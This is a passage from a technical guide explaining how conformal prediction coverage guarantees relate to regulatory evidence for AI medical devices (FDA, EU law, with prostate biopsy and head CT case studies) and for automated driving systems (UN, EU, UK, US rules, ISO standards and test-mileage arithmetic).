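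coverage ≥ 1 − α − (2/(n + 1)) × Σ d(calibration case i, new case).

For the referral clinic, assume again that lesions within each class are alike in both places. The largest change in any event's probability is for malignancy, which rises from 5% to 40%, so the distance is 0.35. The formula then guarantees only about 25% coverage, although actual coverage is 89.5%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the factor of two is unnecessary when all the calibration cases come from a single population. Dropping it raises the guarantee to 60%, still far below actual coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to losses other than a simple miss.

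In practice, the distance is rarely available. It compares photographs together with their correct diagnoses, so estimating it requires labelled photographs from the new clinic. Photographs also vary so much that a direct comparison would almost never find any overlap, even between two samples from the same clinic. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating the distance without knowing the two distributions' densities "impractical".

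The manufacturer could instead compare the scores in the calibration data with those in the new setting, since coverage depends only on how many scores fall below the threshold. The relevant measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports distances between 0.68 and 0.96 for the prediction tasks that failed worst during the COVID-19 pandemic. But scores for the true diagnosis require labelled cases from the new setting, and with those the manufacturer can measure coverage there directly.

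Barber and colleagues accept that their bound is useful only to someone who already knows the mismatch is small. If a manufacturer cites the bound, the assessor should ask where the manufacturer got its value for the distance.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the manufacturer knows how the patients differ, it can correct for the difference. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer for a given input stays the same.

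1. Find the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times as common an input x is in actual use as in the calibration population.
2. Compute the calibration scores as usual and give each one the weight w of its case.
3. Give the new patient's own weight to an imaginary score of infinity, which plays the role of the "plus one" in the ordinary rule.
4. Add up the weights from the smallest score upwards. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches the target share of all the weight.
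5. Display every diagnosis whose score is at most the threshold.

In the first example, nine scores and an 80% target gave an ordinary threshold of 0.58. Suppose the scores 0.30, 0.58 and 0.83 belong to older patients, who make up a third of the calibration population but two thirds of the clinic's patients. Older patients then have a weight of 2 and younger ones 0.5. For a new older patient, the total weight is 11: 6 for the three older calibration patients, 3 for the six younger ones and 2 for the new patient. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of weights reaches 80% of 11, or 8.8. The running total is 7 at the score of 0.58 and 9 at 0.83, so the threshold rises to 0.83. A lesion with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which previously got an empty list, now gets all three diagnoses.

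Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise with five input variables. They resampled the test cases to create a known shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. On the shifted data, ordinary conformal prediction had 82.2% coverage, and the weighted method using the true ratio had 90.8%. They then estimated the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being from the shifted set, the estimated ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). Average coverage with estimated ratios was 91.0%.

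This is encouraging for simple data, but a photograph has far more than five variables. Even in this experiment, one type of classifier sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99. If a clinic uses a type of camera absent from the calibration set, no finite weight can represent it, and a method that accounts for this has to list every diagnosis.

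The ratio is easier to estimate if only one recorded characteristic has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that shares only the proportion of its patients with a sensitive trait. That proportion is enough if patients who match on that trait are alike in both hospitals. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting for a change in prevalence. For the referral clinic, each malignant calibration case gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each benign one 0.60/0.95 = 0.63.

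A wrong ratio leads to the wrong coverage. Suppose the manufacturer expected 20% prevalence and chose weights that covered 85% of malignant lesions and 97.5% of benign ones. Overall coverage would be 95% at the expected prevalence, but only 92.5% if the true prevalence were 40%. Barber and colleagues note that badly estimated weights can also reduce coverage where there was no shift to correct.

Weighting also makes the sample less informative, because a few cases receive most of the weight. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². With the referral clinic's weights, the example device's 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 279. The basic guarantee is again only an average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a guarantee for one frozen device, but it requires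 a stricter coverage level. According to the paper, when some inputs are 21 times as common in use as in calibration, bounds scaled by the largest ratio effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. For the example device, that would leave about 48 cases.

Weighting can also fail because the relationship between inputs and answers has changed. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a pancreatic cancer classifier to patients from a different cohort. Target coverage was 95%, but actual coverage was 84.7% both with and without the weights. The assessor should treat weighting as a proposed correction and require a test on labelled cases from the new setting.

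### Why data can reject a match but not prove one

Exchangeability is partly an assumption about future patients. The same calibration set could come before a year in which nothing changes or one in which every clinic replaces its cameras, so no calculation on that set can rule out such a change. But data from the new setting can show that the assumption is false.

Barber and colleagues point to sequential tests developed by Vovk. Under exchangeability, each new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far. The test works like a series of fair bets that the ranks will be uneven. If the cases are exchangeable, a bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, so reaching it is good evidence of a mismatch.

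A test may find no difference only because its sample was too small. Suppose the manufacturer checks 100 labelled patients at the referral clinic and rejects the match if the device misses ten or more, which would happen about 3% of the time if coverage were 95%. The variant device's true coverage there is 89.5%, yet the test would fail to detect the drop 39% of the time. A very large sample, on the other hand, can reveal differences too small to matter. A confidence limit on coverage at the new site is therefore more useful than a finding of "no significant difference".

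Checks without labels are cheaper but less reliable. In the network-security audit, the share of cases without a single clear answer rose in all twelve trials, from about 10% to between 42% and 85% for the baseline model. But in the kidney study, one model gave a single answer for every patient at the new site while its coverage was only about 24%. A sudden rise in long or empty lists is therefore a reason to investigate, but steady list sizes don't show that coverage has held. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) proposed using conformal prediction to estimate a device's accuracy at a site without labels. These estimates can help a manufacturer decide where to collect labels, but they can't detect a change in the correct diagnosis for photographs that look the same.

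Sampling records can provide evidence that the data alone can't. If a manufacturer lists all eligible patients at the intended clinics, draws calibration and test cases from that list at random and obtains a reference diagnosis for each one, the cases are exchangeable by design. An assessor can verify this from the protocol, the dated patient list and the count of exclusions. A description such as "images from several leading hospitals" omits how the hospitals and images were chosen. If the manufacturer used a convenience sample (cases that were easy to get), the assessor should limit the coverage claim to that collection until tests at representative sites support a wider one. Even a perfect random sample represents only the period in which the manufacturer drew it, so monitoring is still needed after the sale to detect later changes.

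## What a guarantee can support for medical devices

In both the US and the EU, whether a medical device may be sold depends on what happens to patients when doctors use it. A coverage figure describes only the lists the software displays, so it isn't enough for that decision, even if it holds for the patients and clinics the device is meant for.

### The legal tests

For a high-risk device, the FDA requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Under its regulations, a device is safe if the probable health benefits of its intended use outweigh the probable risks. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. New types of low- or moderate-risk device must meet the same standard, and the FDA writes extra rules for a device type if they are needed to meet it.

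On the 510(k) route, the manufacturer instead shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A coverage figure is hard to use in that comparison, because makers of most diagnostic devices report sensitivity (the share of diseased patients who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative). Suppose the maker of the example device tests it on 1,000 new lesions, of which 50 are malignant. The list omits the true diagnosis for 49 lesions, all benign, so observed coverage is 95.1%. All 50 malignant lesions have the correct diagnosis on their lists, but 570 of the 950 benign lesions have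 a malignant diagnosis on theirs.

If any malignant diagnosis on the list counts as a positive test, the device has an observed sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 380/950, or 40%. A predicate with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss two or three of these cancers but raise 190 false alarms instead of 570. Whether the new device is as safe and effective depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. The coverage figure would be the same whether the device had raised 100 false alarms or 900.

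### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft that describes the evidence the agency would like to see for AI devices. Even the final version will be non-binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finishing it on the agency's second-tier list. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made it a top priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

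The draft recommends that test data come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Because calibration sets the threshold, a conformal guarantee is part of model development in the FDA's terms, and the manufacturer still has to test the finished device.

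The manufacturer should also fix its endpoints, success criteria and analysis plan before the study begins. The FDA says a point estimate alone is generally not acceptable as the primary analysis. The usual approach is to compare one end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval with a performance goal set in advance. This leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so it is stricter than the one-sided 95% limits used so far for the example device.

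| Result for the example device | One-sided 95% limit | Limit from a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 49 omissions in 1,000 cases | Coverage of at least 93.8% | Coverage of at least 93.6% |
| No omissions in 50 cancers | At most 5.8% of cancers missed | At most 7.1% of cancers missed |
| Cancers needed, with none missed, to support a 5% limit | 59 | 72 |

A manufacturer that uses its coverage target as its performance goal will therefore almost always fail. To show at least 95% coverage under this convention, a device can omit the true diagnosis in at most 36 of 1,000 test cases, but a device with exactly 95% coverage omits it in 50 on average. The manufacturer should either calibrate to a higher target or set a lower goal that it can justify clinically.

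If the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA expects a sample large enough to support it statistically. Otherwise, the draft asks only for reasonable numbers of patients in each subgroup. Subgroups should generally be defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. The maker of the example device can therefore report its result for 12 patients with dark skin as context, but can't advertise it.

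In the draft, the FDA also recommends telling reviewers how uncertain the device's outputs are. It suggests measuring this uncertainty with repeatability and reproducibility studies, which test whether the output changes when the same or different operators measure the same patient again. It mentions that smartphone skin-lesion analysers may be sensitive to small changes in rotation, lighting or noise. A conformal result also seems to fit the recommendation, but it isn't the method the FDA suggests.

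An assessor can learn little about this kind of stability from coverage. A doctor could photograph the same lesion twice and get "naevus" the first time and "naevus or melanoma" the second. If the lesion is a naevus, both lists count as correct, but they may lead to different decisions. The assessor should ask how often a second photograph adds or removes a malignant diagnosis.

Rejecting poor photographs during testing can make a model look better than it is, as can excluding difficult cases from a calibration set. The FDA therefore recommends reporting the share of rejected images and repeating the analysis with each one counted as a failure.

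### Where the result belongs in a submission

The draft assigns each kind of evidence to a part of the submission. Applied to a conformal or risk-control claim, its recommendations divide the evidence roughly as follows.

| Part of the submission | What the guarantee contributes | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Software description | The score, the threshold, the calibration rule and the calibration data | How the manufacturer chose the model, and which data it used for each decision |
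| Performance testing | Observed coverage or risk on new cases, with confidence limits | Sensitivity, specificity, list lengths, abstentions, subgroup results, repeatability and tests with doctors |
| Risk management file | A limit on how often the list omits a dangerous diagnosis | The harm each omission could cause, and the measures that reduce it |
| Labelling | The coverage claim | An explanation of what the list means and how doctors should use it |

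The threshold is part of the device, so if the manufacturer recalibrates after the test, the test results apply to an earlier version. The FDA wants the submission to identify any differences between the tested and released versions and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer that plans to recalibrate after authorisation can ask the agency to approve the procedure in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

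According to the draft, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, so a warning label may not make up for weak evidence on cancers. The agency encourages manufacturers to discuss new validation methods with it early. A manufacturer that wants to use coverage as a primary endpoint should do so before collecting test data, because the draft's examples of performance metrics include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values but not coverage.

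In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept less certainty about these devices' benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The example device chooses from a fixed set of diagnoses, so this possible change gives its maker no reason to submit less evidence.

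### Testing the doctor and the device together

The example device assists a doctor, who decides whether to order a biopsy. For such imaging aids, the FDA says the main evidence typically comes from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. The model's standalone performance may also support the submission.

Two reader studies of the same software could give opposite results. Suppose doctors judge the 1,000 test lesions first without the device and then with it.

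| | Doctors alone | With the device, result A | With the device, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers sent for biopsy, out of 50 | 42 | 46 | 41 |
| Benign lesions sent for biopsy, out of 950 | 190 | 285 | 152 |

The device displays the same lists in both studies, so its coverage is the same. In result A, doctors take each mention of melanoma seriously, find four more cancers and order 95 more biopsies of benign lesions. In result B, doctors begin to ignore the word "melanoma" after seeing too many false alarms. They order fewer unnecessary biopsies but miss one more cancer than they would have without the device.

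Even result A is weak evidence of a benefit. If the device changed the doctors' decisions on only four cancers, all for the better, there would be a one in eight probability of all four changes going the same way, for better or worse, by chance alone. A real reader study would use more cancers and several doctors, and would have to account for different doctors judging the same lesions.

### European device law

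The EU Medical Device Regulation requires a device to perform as its manufacturer intends and to be safe when used that way. Any remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, given the generally acknowledged state of the art. The regulation sets no minimum for coverage or accuracy.

One of its requirements does come close to a statistical guarantee. Diagnostic devices must be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of their accuracy. A confidence limit on coverage can be part of that statement. The manufacturer must still show that the limit is good enough for the device's intended purpose.

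It does so mainly through a clinical evaluation, for which it must specify and justify the level of clinical evidence. EU guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation of medical software into three parts:

- a valid clinical association, meaning that the software's output relates to the patient's condition;
- technical performance, meaning that the software reliably produces the correct output from its inputs;
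- clinical performance, meaning that the output is clinically relevant when the intended users apply it to the intended patients.

Coverage on a test set is mainly evidence of technical performance. It can also be evidence of clinical performance if the test cases represent the intended patients and the manufacturer reports errors that matter clinically, such as missed cancers. It can't establish a clinical benefit, which the regulation defines as a positive effect on a person's health, patient management or public health. Better diagnosis can count as a benefit, but a longer list of possible diagnoses doesn't necessarily improve diagnosis just because it includes the right one.

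The device's risk class affects how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must be involved. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, and the regulation requires a clinical investigation unless an exception applies. Because a missed melanoma can kill, a manufacturer that puts a lesion classifier below class III should explain why.

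Device makers must also prepare for the AI Act. In June 2025, the EU's AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) endorsed joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the Act fits with medical device law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so an assessor should check the guidance against the amended Act.

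The amendment allows the EU to limit many of the Act's requirements for high-risk products, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. It can do this only where the product's own law gives equal or better protection, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission must first adopt further rules, due by August 2027. The amending law's stated aim is to reduce duplication while preserving the level of protection. The high-risk rules apply to medical devices only from August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

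A second change, still pending, is the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act only a limited role. Medical Device Network reports doubts about when, or whether, all of the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, will be added to device law. None of these changes removes the clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer has no reason to wait for them before testing its device with doctors.

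### Prostate biopsies

Pathologists were among the first to test conformal prediction on a large clinical collection. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes a system trained on 7,788 digitised prostate biopsies from 1,192 men in a Swedish study and tested on 3,059 biopsies from another 676 men. When the system could not narrow its prediction to one answer at the chosen confidence level, it flagged the biopsy as unreliable so that a pathologist could review it.

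On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanner as the training data, the system without conformal prediction made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction it made one, but it also flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for pathologists to review.

The relevant figure for an assessor is one error among the 619 biopsies that the system did not flag. If these biopsies were independent, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval for the error rate would be 0.9%. But the test collection averaged more than four biopsies per man, so the true limit is probably higher.

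On rare types of prostate tissue, the system made three errors instead of 44, but it flagged 80% of the biopsies, far more than for ordinary tissue. Flagging them is safer than giving confident wrong answers, though it offers pathologists little help with such tissue. The researchers also used conformal prediction to look for mismatches with outside data, and samples of 10 to 49 biopsies were enough to reveal systematic differences at other laboratories or on other scanners. A hospital could run a similar check before using a device.

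### Head scans in Boston

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applied risk control to head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to help radiologists decide which scans to read first. The method sorts scans into three groups and does not produce lists of diagnoses.

1. An existing model estimates the probability of a serious abnormality, such as a haemorrhage or tumour, in each slice of the scan.
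2. A second function combines these estimates into one score for the whole scan.
3. Scans above an upper threshold go into a high-risk group and those below a lower threshold into a low-risk group. The software abstains on the rest.
4. *Learn then Test* sets the thresholds on labelled scans from the hospital, using exact binomial limits.

The guarantees concern the positive predictive value, which is the share of scans labeled high-risk that are abnormal, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of scans labeled low-risk that are normal. The researchers used 3,000 of 9,122 consecutive scans to build and calibrate the system and tested it on the rest. They aimed for a positive predictive value of 90% and a negative predictive value of 95%.

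The software abstained on 14% of scans and raised 8 false alarms, compared with 233 for a single threshold with the same negative predictive value and no abstentions. False alarms made up 5% of the scans the software flagged as abnormal and 45% of those the single threshold flagged.

These percentages imply that the single threshold flagged about 520 scans, of which about 285 were abnormal. The triage system put only about 160 scans in the high-risk group, of which about 150 were abnormal. Roughly half of the abnormal scans that the single threshold would have flagged were therefore in the uncertain or low-risk group. A guarantee on predictive value doesn't limit how many abnormal scans fall outside the high-risk group, so an assessor should also ask for sensitivity.

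A guaranteed negative predictive value can also be trivial. Among the example device's patients, 5% of lesions are malignant, so software that called every lesion benign would have a negative predictive value of 95%.

The researchers also tested the system on 827 scans that a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had labelled with particular care. The positive predictive value met its target on these scans, but the negative predictive value did not. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from routine radiology reports that had probably missed some abnormalities, so the system learned to treat those cases as normal. Missing the negative target is more dangerous than missing the positive one, because the tool might lead radiologists to delay reading a scan that shows an abnormality.

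The study does make a good case for local calibration. Thresholds that an expert had set by hand for the same model had a positive predictive value of 92% on the carefully labelled scans but only 70% on the larger collection. A manufacturer could sell software that each hospital calibrates on its own cases, and the FDA asks in its draft for a description of any calibration that users must perform. The assessor would then have to judge whether hospitals can label their cases well enough.

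The study was retrospective, so no radiologist acted on the results. It can't show whether the triage system shortened waiting times or delayed the reading of an abnormal scan. Measuring those outcomes would require a study in which radiologists use the software on new patients.

### The claim to accept and the claim to refuse

Suppose the example device's file contains the test on 1,000 new lesions, that each lesion came from a different patient, and that the manufacturer drew them at random from eligible patients at three US clinics. The manufacturer planned both analyses in advance. Each limit then has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the manufacturer can be 95% confident in both together. The evidence supports this claim:

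"For patients like those at the three clinics we tested, the displayed list contains the reference diagnosis for at least 93.6% of all lesions and at least 92.9% of malignant lesions (95% confidence in both figures). It also includes a malignant diagnosis for about 60% of benign lesions."

The assessor can accept the guarantee as evidence of how the software performs. To approve the device as a diagnostic aid, the assessor would also need a reader study showing that doctors make better decisions with it, or at least equally good ones if the manufacturer claims some other benefit.

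The assessor should refuse this stronger claim:

"If the list contains no malignant diagnosis, the doctor can safely rule out cancer."

The test results are consistent with a device that misses up to 7.1% of cancers. If 40% of benign lesions also get a list with no malignant diagnosis, up to 0.9% of patients with such a list could have cancer at the tested prevalence of 5%. At the referral clinic, where 40% of lesions are malignant, the figure could reach 10.6%, even if the device performed as well on each class there as in the test. To make the claim, a manufacturer would have to test more cancers, limit the claim to clinics with a stated prevalence, and show what happens to the patients whom doctors send home.

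## What a guarantee can support for vehicles

The example device gives one list per patient, but a self-driving car makes many predictions every second, and almost no errors in these predictions hurt anyone. Vehicle regulators judge how the car drives, so a manufacturer with a coverage guarantee for one component, such as the pedestrian-detection software, still has to show how that component's errors affect the risk of a crash.

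### How regulators approve automated driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, including steering, braking and watching the road. It does so only in the conditions the manufacturer designed it for, which engineers call its operational design domain. These might include dry motorways but not snow.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU type-approval rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. The system must be free of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but manufacturers may use another measure if they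 can justify it. The exemptions these vehicles rely on limit each type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for automated valet parking only.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for automated driving under two separate agreements. Parties to the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Their version, UN Regulation No. 185, will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Each party should now begin bringing some or all of it into national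 law, or explain in writing why it can't, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Both versions cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road, even if only in some situations. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It does this mainly with a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

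The UN rules leave the statistics largely to the manufacturer. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the meetings. A proposed explanation of one clause encourages manufacturers to show the calculations behind the number of people in a test (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). But GlobalAutoRegs also records that drafters removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size from a proposal on testing the system's fallback response. A manufacturer may therefore include a conformal guarantee in its safety case, but the rules contain no coverage figure that would make it sufficient.

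Britain requires type approval and then a separate authorisation, which confirms that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The British government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles for that decision, again proposes the careful and competent driver as the standard. The draft describes this driver by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and sets no maximum crash rate. The government expects that if each vehicle behaves this way, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Behaviour tests alone can't establish this, because a failure too rare to appear in a test could still cause most of the deaths. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026).

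In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, no federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA began work on such requirements on 10 March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The law requires any new standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms. Coverage calculated from a manufacturer's own recordings would be hard to turn into an objective test, because another set of recordings could give a different result.

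A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet an existing standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel, can apply for an exemption. One of the four legal grounds is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and comments are open until July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that Congress is considering bills that could create a federal framework.

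### What the engineering standards ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. Manufacturers following the standard set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive validation targets from it, such as a number of hours driven without a particular failure. They choose the numbers themselves.

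The standard offers a way to connect a component's failures to harm:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(nobody can avoid the accident) × P(severe harm).

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails to detect someone for more than a second once in 1,000 hours. In one in 100 of those cases, the person is in the vehicle's path. In one in ten of those, neither the vehicle nor the pedestrian can avoid a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier events, the death rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This hazard alone would use up the European Commission's entire suggested allowance.

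By the rule of three, about 3,000 hours without such a failure would support the first number with 95% confidence. Testing the death rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death, 10,000 times as long. But a coverage guarantee for the detector bears only on the first number, so the other three need separate evidence. If the detector mostly loses people who step out from between parked cars, the chance that a person it loses is in the vehicle's path could be one in ten, which would make the death rate ten times as high.

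The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes a similar shortcut in its guidance on the EU rules. A manufacturer can split a risk target into smaller targets and test each one separately if harm requires several failures at once and those failures are independent enough. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they both miss one pedestrian in a million. But if heavy rain or dark clothing makes the scanner fail in 5% of the cases where the camera fails, they both miss one pedestrian in 20,000, which is 50 times as many. Separate guarantees for the two sensors would be the same in both cases, so the assessor should ask how often the scanner detected the pedestrians the camera missed.

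ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. The manufacturer translates the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component and its data, then argues that the remaining errors are acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the whole autonomous product and measurable indicators tied to the claims, so that later data can show when a claim is false. Neither document sets a general minimum for accuracy or coverage.

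### From frames to miles

Perception software usually processes a stream of images, or frames, and developers often count its errors per frame or per object. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second with 99% coverage per frame, and one pedestrian is always in view. On average, it misses that pedestrian in one frame out of 100, or once every ten seconds. At 30 miles an hour, that is 360 misses an hour, or 12 a mile.

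The best-known study of test mileage used a figure of about one death per 92 million miles for American drivers. To match that rate, the vehicle could have one death for every 1.1 billion missed frames. Whether it matches the rate depends on what happens after each miss. Most misses last a tenth of a second, and tracking software can fill the gap by assuming that a pedestrian seen a moment ago is still there.

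Long runs of misses are more dangerous than the same number of scattered misses. In an hour, one detector might miss 360 single frames, spread evenly, while another might lose a pedestrian ten times, for 3.6 seconds each time. Both have 99% coverage, but at 30 miles an hour a vehicle using the second detector travels 48 metres during each gap.

Under the EU rules, if another car cuts in and the gap is closing at 60 km/h, an automated vehicle must avoid a collision when the cars are at least 1.64 seconds from impact. The European Commission's calculation assumes that emergency braking starts within 0.1 seconds, which is one frame at ten frames a second. If the detector misses the other car for a further half second, a vehicle that would just have stopped in time hits it at a closing speed of about 36 km/h. An assessor should therefore ask for the distribution of how long misses last at the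 distances and speeds where a delay matters.

The definition of a miss also matters. Some conformal methods for object detection enlarge the boxes a detector draws so that each box contains the whole object with a stated probability. The guarantee may cover only objects the detector has found, in which case an undetected pedestrian doesn't count as a failure. If the detector finds 96% of pedestrians and 99% of the enlarged boxes contain the whole person, the share of all pedestrians inside a box is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95%.

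### A million frames from 200 drives

Frames from one drive share its weather, light and route, so, like repeated photographs of one patient, they are not independent. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same drive. A million frames from 200 drives give 5,000 frames per drive, or a little over eight minutes each.

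| Correlation within a drive | Effective number of independent frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 19,600 |
| 0.1 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 200 |

A correlation of just 0.01 between frames from the same drive is easy to overlook, but it reduces the effective sample size by 98%. If the detector missed 1% of the million frames and the frames were independent, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 1.02%. If all the frames in a drive succeeded or failed together, the same miss rate would mean two failures in 200 drives, and the upper limit would be 3.1%.

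A manufacturer can avoid estimating the correlation between frames by treating each drive as a single unit. It scores each of the 200 calibration drives by the highest nonconformity score in any of its frames, and uses the 196th smallest of these drive scores as the threshold. If the drives are independent draws from the same population, the manufacturer can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of new drives will contain no miss, however correlated the frames within a drive are.

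This guarantee is much more useful than 99% per frame, but it is still far from a crash rate. At 30 miles an hour, each drive covers about 4.2 miles, so the guarantee allows one drive with a miss about every 83 miles. Even with the largest score as the threshold, the strongest guarantee 200 drives can support is an average of one such drive in 201, or one every 840 miles.

### How many miles would settle the question

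Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much test driving would show that autonomous vehicles are as safe as people. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the vehicles had no fatal crashes, the distance needed for 95% confidence would be

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover roughly 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles. The researchers calculated that the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the vehicles' death rate to within 20%.

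The calculation assumes that the vehicles and the risk stay the same, but developers change the software often, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. The calculation also considers only deaths. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the RAND figures.

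Later deployments have made it possible to compare injury rates. By January 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. The British government's consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

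These results are much stronger evidence of safety than any coverage figure, because they count harm on real roads. But they apply only to one operator in the places where it drove. They also mostly compare Waymo with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while the British and UN standard is a careful and competent driver. And 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates reliably. At the RAND rate, human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths over that distance, with a 54% chance of none.

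Crash reports alone are less informative. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. An assessor can't tell whether 517 is high or low without knowing the miles driven, the severity of the crashes and a comparable count for human drivers.

Near misses could provide faster evidence. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of near-miss indicators on human driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an automated vehicle may have a different ratio of near misses to crashes than human drivers, so the manufacturer would have to show that the indicator works for its own system.

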